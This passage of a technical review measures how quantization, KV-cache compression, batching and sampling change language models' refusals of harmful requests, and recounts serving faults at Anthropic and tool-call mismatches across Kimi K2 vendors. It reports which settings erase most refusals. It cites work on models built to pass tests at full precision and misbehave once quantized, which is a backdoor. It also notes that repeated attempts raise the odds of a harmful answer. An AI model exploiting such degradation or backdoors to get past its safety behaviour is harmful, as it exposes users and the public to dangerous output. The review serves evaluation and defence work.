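Kadadekar worked alone, tested only models with 7 billion weights or fewer, and relied on automated labels. A second AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 answers. Its labels matched the first judge's on 89.9% of them and did not change the status of any of the ten cases. Two AI judges may still make the same mistakes, so results from other teams are important.

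*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (Twagirayezu and Mitra, 2026) found a similar but smaller effect. It tested five models with 7 to 8 billion weights on 450 harmful medical requests. GPTQ at 8 bits made almost no difference. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B's refusals fell from 37.3% to 30.7%, or about 30 fewer requests refused, while its accuracy on medical exam questions dropped only from 59.6% to 58.9%. Llama-3.1-8B refused slightly more often than before. Qwen's 6.6-point drop in refusals is below Kadadekar's threshold for a hidden danger, but refusals again fell while accuracy barely changed.

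The language of the request can make a large difference. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) reports tests of three models on the same harmful instructions in English, Korean and Arabic. The table shows the percentage of safe answers.

| Model | Language | Full precision | FP8 | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
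| Gemma-7B | English | 92.9 | 92.4 | 93.7 | 93.4 |
| Gemma-7B | Korean | 50.9 | 48.5 | 45.3 | 43.9 |
| Gemma-7B | Arabic | 57.1 | 57.7 | 56.0 | 55.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | English | 83.3 | 82.3 | 80.6 | 78.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Korean | 15.2 | 14.6 | 9.6 | 6.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Arabic | 31.9 | 30.4 | 24.7 | 15.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | English | 87.1 | 86.7 | 87.7 | 87.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Korean | 81.3 | 81.0 | 80.2 | 74.5 |
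| Qwen-2.5-7B | Arabic | 81.4 | 79.2 | 77.6 | 72.3 |

In English, the 4-bit versions lost at most 4.6 points, far less than Kadadekar's worst cases. In Arabic, GPTQ cut Llama's safe answers by half. A developer who tested refusals only in English would have missed most of this loss. FP8 changed the results by at most 2.4 points.

Al Hakim and colleagues did not count nonsensical answers as safe, so some of the lost safe answers may have become nonsense rather than harmful advice. The GPTQ version of Llama was also damaged enough for a quality test to detect, since its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about safety fell from 76.5% to 34.7%.

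Quantization does not always make a model refuse less. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates on harmful requests of 88.9% in BF16, 89.7% in FP8 and 88.5% in NVFP4, a 4-bit format from Nvidia. The share of harmless requests the model answered also stayed within one percentage point. These averages are reassuring, but they could hide some requests changing from refused to answered while others changed the other way. The developer also ran the tests itself and has an interest in showing that its quantized models are safe.

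*Q-resafe* (2025), by contrast, reports that attacks succeeded more often after quantization to 8 bits as well as 4. It tested AWQ with attacks that varied the sampling settings to obtain a harmful answer, which is a harder test than a plain request. Some of the other methods it examined train the model further during quantization. When the training examples were deliberately harmful, attacks succeeded up to 83.7% of the time, so the choice of data can matter more than the rounding.

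Safety behaviours other than refusal can also change. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) compared number formats on sets of 300 prompts. At 4 bits, the model still followed ordinary instructions well, but it complied with more harmful requests and deceived more often. The effect on deception was larger.

Model size may explain part of the disagreement. Al Hakim and colleagues cite Kharinaev and colleagues (2025), who found that larger models behaved more consistently across quantization methods. Kadadekar's results fit this pattern, with the biggest losses in models with fewer than 3 billion weights. But he warns against applying his results to much larger systems without testing those systems.

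All these losses were accidental, but Egashira and colleagues showed in 2024 that someone can deliberately make a model that passes tests at full precision and misbehaves once quantized.

### Quantizing the cache

Quantizing the KV cache can make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, even if the weights stay at full precision. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) tested this in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* on 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. They took the harmful requests that each model refused with a 16-bit cache and measured how many it complied with after they quantized the cache.

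With a 4-bit cache, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 90.3% of these requests, Mistral-7B with 15.2% and Llama-3.1-8B with 0.8%. Gemma-2-9B kept nearly all its refusals at 3 bits but lost 91.8% of them at 2 bits. Every bit width below 16 was either unsafe for at least one model or saved less memory than the most robust models allowed.

Xu and colleagues call the loss silent because operators usually monitor perplexity, which measures how improbable a model finds ordinary text (higher is worse). Mistral-7B's perplexity rose by only 3%, so its loss was easy to miss. But Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity was 1,803 times higher even at 6 bits, which any quality test would have caught.

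A few positions in the cached keys and values hold very large numbers, which helps to explain the damage. These numbers force the quantization levels far apart, as the weight of −2.8 did in the four-number example. If the values related to refusing are small, rounding erases them. For Gemma-2-9B at 2 bits, giving every 64 positions their own scale reduced the loss from 92.0% to 2.7%. The same change barely helped Qwen2.5-7B at 4 bits, but keeping the cache of its first two layers in 16 bits reduced the loss to 1.9% and used 7% more cache memory.

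Most of these experiments simulated the rounding, but Xu and colleagues also tested vLLM's real FP8 cache with Qwen2.5-7B. They tried two variants, both of which an operator might describe as "FP8". The model lost 30.3% of its refusals with the variant in which the next number above 1 is 1.25, and 7.1% with the one in which it is 1.125.

Larger models tolerated more compression, but only up to a point. Mistral-Small, with 24 billion weights, remained safe at 4 bits, but Qwen2.5-72B lost 98.4% of its refusals at 2 bits. Severe quantization can also make a model refuse harmless requests. With a 2-bit cache, Yi-1.5-9B complied with 54.9% of the unsafe requests it had previously refused, and the share of harmless requests it refused rose from 2.0% to 85.2%.

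### Batching changes fewer decisions

Batch size affects refusals because it can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Kadadekar's study of batching began with three models of 1 to 3 billion weights, greedy decoding and batches of 1 to 32 requests. Changing the batch flipped labels on 0.51% of safety prompts but only 0.14% of ordinary knowledge and reasoning prompts, which suggested that batching was especially harmful to safety.

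A manual check weakened that conclusion. Kadadekar read 63 of the changed answers and found a real change in behaviour in only 17. In most of the others, the model had still refused, but in different words that the automatic scoring misread. Correcting for this lowered the rate of changed behaviour on safety prompts to about 0.16%, close to the uncorrected rate for ordinary prompts. Only one person checked the answers, so this figure is approximate.

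Kadadekar then extended the test to 15 models and 127,224 results. Safety labels flipped 0.94 times as often as the labels of ordinary prompts, so batching did not generally affect safety more. The rate ranged from 0% to 2.39% across models. The type of safety training made no detectable difference, but models whose text changed more often under batching also had more safety flips (correlation 0.91). Scoring at this stage was automatic, so the results may include false flips like those the manual check had removed.

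The flips did not consistently make models less safe. Across the 15 models, 159 answers changed from complying to refusing and 81 changed the other way. The separate experiment on the content of other requests in the batch found no overall effect, but 28 of its 31 flips were in the unsafe direction. Kadadekar could confirm that requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases, so this experiment is weak evidence about whether other users' requests caused the flips.

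In the last stage, Kadadekar tested the cause by rerunning 55 prompts whose scores had changed in the first stage, using vLLM on an H100 GPU. Twenty-two labels flipped with standard kernels, but none flipped with batch-invariant kernels, and every text stayed the same. This is strong evidence that the order of addition caused the 22 flips. The 40% flip rate does not apply to ordinary requests, because he had chosen the prompts for their instability. The other 33 prompts kept their labels on this GPU even with standard kernels, which shows how much borderline decisions depend on the exact setup.

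In 10,000 harmful requests, a flip rate of 0.16% means 16 changed decisions, some of them towards refusal, while a fall of 12 to 68 points, as in Kadadekar's nine hidden dangers, means 1,200 to 6,800 fewer refusals. The gap is much smaller for the better formats, such as Q5_K_M, where the refusal rate changed by at most 2.7 points. Kadadekar therefore recommends checking the effect of quantization before that of batching.

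### Sampling settings

Random sampling can also change whether a model refuses, even when the weights and arithmetic stay the same. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four models with 7 to 12 billion weights on 876 harmful prompts, using four temperatures and five random seeds at each. An AI judge labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At temperature 0, the label changed between seeds for an average of 7.8% of prompts. At temperature 1, it changed for 19.4%.

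Larsen's measure is much broader than Kadadekar's, which may help explain why it gives 7.8% rather than 0.16%, even though seeds should make no difference at temperature 0. Larsen counts a prompt if any of five answers differs from the others, even if the only change is from refusal to partial compliance. The judge also labelled identical answers inconsistently for nine of the 154 prompts to which Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer five times. Larsen had no manual check like the one that reduced Kadadekar's figure, so the true rate at temperature 0 is probably lower than 7.8%.

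A higher temperature made individual decisions less predictable, but it did not make the models comply more often. Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, perhaps because some answers became too incoherent to help. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label of a single answer matched the most common label from five seeds 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

This variation matters because users can repeat a request that was refused. If a model complies with a request 10% of the time, a user who makes five independent attempts has a 41% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. With greedy decoding and fixed arithmetic, all five attempts would give the same result. A test at temperature 0 may therefore understate what a persistent user can obtain from a service that samples at temperature 1.

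Labels are least stable for borderline requests. In Larsen's more detailed analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, 89.3% of 112 copyright-related requests had unstable labels, compared with none of 15 requests about self-harm. In all four models, prompts the models complied with more often tended to have less stable labels.

The effect of the inference engine may follow the same pattern. Pape and colleagues ran jailbreaks on several engines. About half succeeded against the DeepSeek model whose results varied by 8.9 points. Only 2% succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B on vLLM, and it remained robust on every engine.

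## How have faults in serving escaped evaluation?

In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving stack made some of its Claude models give worse answers. The company's evaluations did not detect them, and it began to investigate only after users had complained for weeks. *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the faults in much more detail than Anthropic usually gives about its systems.

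Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips. Customers reach it through Anthropic's own API or through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI. The company wants answers to be equally good everywhere, so its engineers have to check each change to the serving stack on several platforms.

| Fault | Models | Start (2025) | End (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
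| Misrouted requests | Sonnet 4 | August 5 | September 4, later on other companies' clouds |
| Corrupted token probabilities | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | August 25 | August 28 (Opus), September 2 (Sonnet) |
| Compiler fault | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | August 26 | September 4 (Haiku), September 12 (Opus 3) |

### Requests on the wrong servers

On August 5, Anthropic's routing software began mistakenly sending 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming version that could read up to a million tokens at once. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more short requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. The postmortem does not explain why those servers gave worse answers to short requests.

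About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. Some users therefore got poor answers repeatedly while others saw nothing unusual. On Bedrock, the share of misrouted requests never exceeded 0.18%, and on Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%.

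An average over all traffic can easily hide a fault like this. Suppose a model answers 70% of test questions correctly on the right servers and 50% on the wrong ones. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the average score drops by 0.16 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the 5% significance level, a developer would need about 1.3 million questions before the misrouting began and as many after. If 16% of requests went to the wrong servers, the developer would need about 3,300 questions each time. A test sent directly to the wrong servers would need only about 90.

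### Corrupted probabilities

On August 25, Anthropic deployed a faulty setting to the TPU servers behind its own API. A speed optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare. Someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. Engineers reversed the change on September 2 and added a test for unexpected characters to their release process.

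### A repair that exposed a deeper fault

The fault in XLA, the compiler that translates programs into instructions for TPU chips, began with an earlier problem. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers discovered that their TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0. They added a workaround and put off dealing with the cause.

The cause was a mismatch between two number formats. The software calculated token probabilities in BF16, but part of the TPU works natively in FP32, and XLA converts some operations to FP32 because this is faster. Suppose the best token has a probability of 0.4010, which BF16 rounds to about 0.4004. If one operation computes the highest probability as 0.4010 and another searches the BF16 values for a token with at least that probability, it finds none, and the best token is dropped. This example is simplified, but operations at different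 precisions in Anthropic's software also gave different results for which token was most probable.

By August 2025, the engineers had traced this problem to an XLA setting that permits the extra precision by default. On August 26, they deployed rewritten sampling code that fixed the problem, and they removed the workaround because they thought they no longer needed it.

But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in an operation called approximate top-k, which finds the most probable tokens. The operation saves time by allowing mistakes among the least probable candidates, where they hardly matter. A compiler error sometimes made it return completely wrong results and drop the most probable token.

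Losing the top token is much worse than ordinary rounding, which usually only swaps tokens with nearly equal probabilities. In the "Paris" example, the loss would raise "the" from 26% to 87% and "located" from 4% to 13%, and the model couldn't give the right answer at that point, however probable that answer had been.

The fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. It also depended on which operations ran before and after and on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and received complaints about Opus 3 that were consistent with it. Engineers could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

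Anthropic then switched to an exact top-k operation, which turned out to have a much smaller performance penalty than it once had, and moved some other operations to FP32. These repairs slightly changed the deployed configuration. The company warned that tokens near the top-p threshold might now be included or excluded differently, so in rare cases users might want to adjust their top-p setting.

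Later accounts sometimes treat these faults as one. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites the incident as a reason to develop statistical tests of served models, but attributes the Thai and Chinese characters to the missing top tokens. Anthropic attributes them to the separate corruption fault.

### Why Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults

Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance checks, and its engineers tried the system themselves. The company also released changes to a small "canary" group first. It gives several reasons why these checks were not enough.

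Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a benchmark that scores only the final answer can miss the fault. For example, a stray foreign word in the working for a mathematics problem may leave the answer correct. Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary so much by chance that a small real drop is hard to detect.

The complaints were also hard to interpret because the faults overlapped and had different symptoms on different platforms, which made the decline look random. When complaints jumped on August 29, staff did not immediately connect them to the load-balancing change made that day. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made the faults harder to reproduce.

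There was also some reason to doubt the complaints. Willison remarks in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. He quotes an early notice in which Anthropic reported 56.5 hours of degraded answers from Opus 4.1. Anthropic later disclosed, in a notice quoted in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025), that a fault had affected some Sonnet 4 requests for almost a month. It added Opus 3 to the affected models only on September 12, in the status log *Model output quality* (2025).

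The company promised to use evaluations that better distinguish a working implementation from a broken one, to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users, and to build better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. Testing the systems that serve users addresses the routing fault most directly, because a test on a separate, correctly configured server could not have found it.

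Some outsiders thought the plan relied too much on evaluations. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically check one small piece of code against a known correct result. His criticism makes sense for top-k, an operation that finds the largest numbers in a list. Its result is easy to check directly, whereas a benchmark detects a mistake only if it changes the final answer. But the top-k fault depended on the batch size and the surrounding operations, so a unit test would have needed to reproduce those conditions too.

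### The same engine inside a different product

A second series of complaints came in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in Claude Code and related products, not to the inference engine. People who used the models directly through the API were unaffected.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long a model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. Internal tests had already shown that this slightly reduced intelligence and made waits much shorter, but the company misjudged how much users would mind the loss. It restored the old default on April 7.

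On March 26, engineers introduced a change to make old sessions cheaper to resume. If a session had been idle for over an hour, the software was supposed to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once, but a bug made it keep deleting reasoning at every later turn. Claude continued to work but gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier decisions, and users noticed it had become forgetful and repetitive.

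The bug passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests and tests of the complete product. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to how the product displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt, the text that an operator places before every conversation. The instruction was to write at most 25 words between tool calls and usually at most 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. Engineers later removed the prompt's lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models with the instruction in place. Anthropic withdrew it on April 20.

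An outside user, Stella Laurenzo, had meanwhile analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, according to InfoQ (2026). She found that Claude had become quicker to edit code and less likely to study it first. Anthropic's account does not confirm all her claims, but it describes similar symptoms.

Anthropic responded by promising that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code instead of a version for testing new features. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt and to roll out changes that might reduce intelligence more slowly. The tests of production systems promised in 2025 would not necessarily have caught these faults, because a test that sends prompts straight to the API bypasses Claude Code, and a short test session ends before it is an hour old.

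Other companies have had incidents with less public explanation. IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026) records that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra gave some customers incomplete or malformed answers for about 11 hours in August 2026. On October 27, OpenAI opened another investigation, titled *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026). Outsiders can't tell from symptoms like these whether the fault lies in the engine, the routing or the surrounding product.

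### One open model, many vendors

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can serve the model on their own systems, where the developer's test results may not apply. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K2 and then received many complaints about the model's tool calls, which are structured requests to other programs, for example to search the web. Moonshot responded by publishing a comparison of vendors.

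Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each vendor the same 4,000 requests and measures two things. Schema accuracy is the share of tool calls that follow the required format. Trigger similarity measures whether the vendor's model calls a tool on the same requests as the official service:

F1 = 2 × (requests where both call a tool) / (vendor's tool calls + official tool calls)

Because the model samples its answers at random, even the official service does not match itself perfectly. In repeated runs, its F1 averaged 84% and never fell below 82.71%, so Moonshot accepts any F1 above 80%. The table shows some of Moonshot's results from November 15, 2025, for the K2-0905 version.

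| Service | Tool calls | Schema accuracy | Trigger similarity (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI (official) | 1,274 | 100% | reference |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 100% | at least 80% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 76.00% | at least 80% |
| Together | 1,266 | 71.96% | at least 80% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 69.52% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84.47% | 50.60% |

The two measures detect different problems. Together called tools at about the right times, but more than a quarter of its calls had the wrong format. All of Groq's calls had the right format, but it often made them on different requests from the official service. Nebius made about half as many calls as the official service. Its F1 implies that the two services called a tool on the same request about 485 times, so Nebius missed about 62% of the official calls.

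In a test of Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of the model, the vendor Chutes instead made more tool calls than the official service, 3,657 compared with 1,958. The F1 of 68.10% implies that Chutes matched nearly all the official calls but added about 1,750 others.

Moonshot sells access to its own service, so it benefits when other vendors look worse. But it published its method and half of the test requests, which lets others repeat part of the comparison. An engineer working with vLLM did this independently and found causes unrelated to the weights.

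In that first attempt, described in vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, K2-0905 made only 218 successful tool calls, while the official service made 1,286. Most of the failures came from the chat template. As a security measure, vLLM passes a template only the settings that the template explicitly declares, and Kimi's template had not declared the setting that adds the marker for the start of the model's reply. Without this marker, the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering.

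Empty messages caused a similar problem. vLLM converted them into a list, and the template then printed the list's code into the prompt. The third fault arose when a conversation contained tool-call labels in another system's format. The model sometimes imitated them, and vLLM could not read the result. The official service avoids this by renaming old labels before the model sees them.

After corrections to the template, the number of successful calls rose to 1,007, but 318 still failed, some because the model tried to use tools that the current request did not offer. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which blocks tokens that would lead to an unavailable tool. The official scores therefore measure the weights together with software that Moonshot had not published. Six services in the comparison, including plain vLLM and SGLang, had a schema accuracy between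 72% and 76%, so the other four may also have lacked such a component.

Other differences came from simple settings. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* (April 2026), Moonshot reports that the wrong sampling settings caused many odd benchmark scores for K2 Thinking. Its official service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in thinking mode. The company also found wide differences among vendors on other tests and expanded its checks to six. These cover sampling settings, image input, long answers, tool calls and programming, but not safety. Running them takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

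### A published score from an unreleased configuration

Sometimes the public never gets to use the configuration that produced a published score. In December 2024, the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation tested a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. The foundation's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives a score of 75.7%, or 87.5% when the model used 172 times as much computation.

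ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the public o3 model, which OpenAI released in April 2025, scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting, it returned answers to only 37 of 100 tasks, too few for a reliable score.

OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview, tuned for chat and other products, and that the preview's computing budget was not available to the public. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, but had not trained the public model on it directly. Nobody can tell how much each difference contributed to the gap between the two models' scores from the scores alone.

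ARC Prize disclosed the change in a note added to its original post, but a developer who chose o3 because of the December score would still have been disappointed. In tests of dangerous abilities, the greater risk is that a model seems harmless with a small computing budget but can do more with a large one.

A released model's published score can go out of date. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI compares the model with recent snapshots of older models and notes that the snapshots' scores may differ slightly from those it published before.

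### Requests that a safety classifier redirects

A provider may also send some requests to another model on purpose. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has classifiers, smaller AI systems that check every request for dangerous uses of subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains how developers can have blocked requests sent to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. By August 2026, the fallback for biology was Opus 5, which Anthropic chose because it is less capable in that field.

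This affected independent benchmarks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When testers counted its refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56%.

Redirected requests had a much smaller effect on another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the classifiers diverted responses to Opus 4.8. The combined score was 22.0%, which implies that the classifiers diverted about 15% of the tasks. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest, so the 5.2-point gap is not an exact measure of the effect of switching models.

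Both types of score are valid, but for different purposes. Judging how dangerous the weights would be if stolen requires a test without the classifiers, while a scientist choosing a model for daily work needs a test with them. Scores from tests with the classifiers may soon be out of date, because Anthropic adjusts the classifiers after release. On August 6, 2026, Anthropic updated the biology classifier on its own platforms, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's to follow, so for a time the same model name referred to different configurations on different platforms.

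The classifiers in Opus 5 and 5.5 also check web pages, files and stored memories that the model reads. Anthropic warns that this content can trigger a fallback even if the user typed nothing suspicious. A benchmark made only of typed questions would miss these fallbacks.

### Lost quality and lost safety

Almost all the measurements in these cases concern quality: wrong characters, bad code, failed tool calls and lower benchmark scores. Neither of Anthropic's two reports includes refusal rates or jailbreak success rates while the faults were active, so we don't know whether Claude became less safe, more cautious or neither.

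Suppose a model has begun its reply to a dangerous request with "I", and the next token is "can't" with a probability of 97% and "can" with 2%. If a fault removes the most probable token, "can" becomes the most likely continuation. The model might still refuse a few words later, or the same fault might insert errors that spoil a harmful answer. Tests on small open models have shown that changing the inference engine can alter the success rate of jailbreaks, but nobody has published such a test for the 2025 faults.

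A serving fault that made a model less safe would probably also be harder to discover than one that made it write broken code. Anthropic found its faults largely because users complained, and someone who asks for dangerous instructions and gets them has no reason to complain.

A serving fault could even raise a model's quality scores. If Fable 5's classifiers stopped working, fewer science questions would end in a refusal, and its score on GPQA Diamond would probably rise. An operator who watched only for falling scores would miss the fault.

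## Can training and deployment be made to compute the same thing?

Training and deployment give bitwise identical results if their software stores numbers in the same formats and adds them in the same order. Ordinary engines vary the order because that makes them faster, so engineers who want identical results must either accept slower software or find fast kernels that keep the order fixed.

### Kernels that always add in the same order

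Thinking Machines wrote batch-invariant kernels for normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. For normalisation, the simplest of the three, the kernel always gives a token's whole list of numbers to one core. A small batch leaves some cores idle but finishes quickly anyway. For matrix multiplication, the engineers used a single kernel for every batch size, with one tile size and one type of tensor-core instruction, and never divided a sum among cores. This was about 20% slower than cuBLAS, Nvidia's standard library, and the slowdown was larger for very small batches.

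Attention needs a different solution, because processing a long conversation would be too slow if the kernel never divided its sums. An ordinary kernel might cut 1,000 cached tokens into four pieces of 250, or into fewer pieces on a busy server. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of the pieces instead of their number, for instance at 256 tokens. It always cuts the 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, so each subtotal covers the same tokens whatever the load.

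The engine must also keep these boundaries when it processes a request in stages. The Thinking Machines version writes new keys and values into the cache before attention starts, so the kernel reads old and new tokens as one list. SGLang had a similar problem with long prompts, which it reads in chunks of up to 8,192 tokens. If two prompts of 6,000 tokens arrive together, the first chunk has room for 2,192 tokens of the second prompt. With pieces of 2,048 tokens, the chunk would end 144 tokens into that prompt's second piece. LMSYS solved this by ending the chunk at the last complete piece.

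### What batch invariance costs

In the first speed test, in September 2025, Qwen3-8B generated 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each on one GPU. vLLM took 26 seconds with its ordinary kernels and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant ones. A better attention kernel reduced the batch-invariant time to 42 seconds. LMSYS soon reported a smaller average slowdown for SGLang's deterministic mode, but still recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

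The feature has since spread to many more models. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation page lists tests on large mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but still describes the feature as beta. In November 2026, *BlockLock* (2026) measured the feature's current overhead in vLLM, and *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured it in both engines.

| Measured by | Deterministic mode | Model | Time compared with ordinary mode |
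|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines, 2025 | vLLM, first versions | Qwen3-8B | 2.1×, then 1.6× |
| LMSYS, 2025 | SGLang | Qwen3-8B | 1.34× on average |
| *BlockLock*, 2026 | vLLM | Qwen3-8B and 14B | more than 2× |
| Xin and colleagues, 2026 | SGLang | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.39× to 1.49× |
| Xin and colleagues, 2026 | SGLang | Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.59× to 6.34× |
| Xin and colleagues, 2026 | vLLM | Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2.83× to 10.3× |

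The 2025 tests timed a fixed job on one GPU, while the last two rows give the time per token on four GPUs under different levels of traffic. The higher figures for 2026 therefore don't mean the kernels became slower. The worst cases come from overloaded servers, where requests arrived faster than the slower kernels could handle them, so the queue kept growing.

Most of this slowdown is avoidable, according to Xin and colleagues. Many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, but the engine uses the batch size to choose which kernel to run and how many pieces to split a sum into. Their system, Detent, keeps the fast kernels and fixes those choices in advance. For Llama-3.1-70B, it had to fix only six values. Detent then measures which permitted settings are fastest for the expected traffic. On the same two large models, it took 1.01 to 1.22 times as long per token as the ordinary engines.

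In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes another way to keep attention fast. Suppose a GPU has 100 cores and each core handles one conversation. If there are 110 conversations, 90 cores sit idle while the last ten are processed. DeepSeek's engineers wrote a second kernel that spreads each of these last conversations over several cores but adds the numbers in the same order as the first kernel. They describe the remaining slowdown as negligible. DeepSeek uses batch-invariant kernels throughout training and inference, so the technique is no longer limited to small demonstrations.

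### Checking fast output afterwards

A service may need repeatable answers for only some requests, such as safety evaluations or audits. But all the requests in a batch run through the same kernels, so one request that needs a repeatable answer can slow down the rest. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured this slowdown with Llama-3.1-8B. SGLang generated 931 tokens per second for 11 ordinary requests, but only 415 when one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer.

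LLM-42, a system largely from Microsoft Research, generates every answer with the ordinary fast kernels. For requests that need to be repeatable, it holds back the new tokens until it has run them through the model again in a deterministic pass. If both passes choose the same tokens, the user receives them. If they differ, LLM-42 keeps the text up to the first difference, takes the next token from the deterministic pass and discards the rest. For example, if the fast kernels continued "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in" with "Queens" and the deterministic pass chose "New", the answer would continue from "in New".

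The check always processes the same number of tokens, with dummy tokens filling any gap. Most kernels add numbers in the same order whenever their input has the same shape, so the fixed size makes the check repeatable without rewriting those kernels. LLM-42 also replaces the cached keys and values from the fast pass with those from the check, because small rounding differences in the cache could otherwise change a later token.

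Checking tokens is quicker than generating them because the GPU can process existing tokens together, as it does with a prompt. Checking took 0.75 milliseconds per token for the smallest groups and 0.05 for groups of 512. But when the check finds a difference, LLM-42 has to regenerate the rest of the group. It regenerated about 7% of tokens when it checked 32 at a time and 46% when it checked 256. Gond and colleagues therefore check short passages from several requests together, which keeps the GPU busy without having to regenerate long passages. With one deterministic request among 11, LLM-42 generated 911 tokens per second, more than twice as many as SGLang's deterministic mode.

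LLM-42's advantage shrinks as more requests need repeatable answers. Xin and colleagues adapted it to a newer version of SGLang and tested it on live traffic with the same Llama model. Judging by their figures, LLM-42 increased the median response time by 20% to 26% when 2% of requests were deterministic, and more than doubled it when half were. SGLang's own deterministic mode added 39% to 49% for all requests. LLM-42 therefore added less delay than SGLang's mode only when up to about a tenth of requests needed to be deterministic, or somewhat more at low traffic. Detent added at most 5.1%, though its developers ran this comparison themselves. LLM-42 also can't yet reuse a prefix cache between the turns of a conversation, which is a serious drawback for agents.

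Other systems fix the shape of the batch during generation. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches with dummy entries, so five requests might run as a batch of eight. *BlockLock*, which uses a similar method, increased vLLM's response time by 5.4% to 6.9% in batches of four.

### Making two engines agree

Batch invariance makes a single engine give the same result for the same input, however requests are batched. Reinforcement learning also needs the training engine's results to match the inference engine's, because a mismatch alone can make training collapse, as the VeXact paper showed.

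In November 2025, the developers of vLLM and TorchTitan, a training engine from the PyTorch project, matched their two engines kernel by kernel. According to vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, they checked every operation in the forward pass, imported vLLM's batch-invariant kernels into TorchTitan, and wrote the corresponding backward-pass kernels needed for training.

They then trained Qwen3 1.7B on the GSM8K mathematics problems. The divergence between the engines was exactly zero throughout, and over 100 steps the model reached a higher reward than in a run with different kernels. But training was 2.4 times slower, partly because they had to switch off torch.compile, which speeds up PyTorch programs. Each engine still had its own copy of the model's code, so a small edit to one could break the match.

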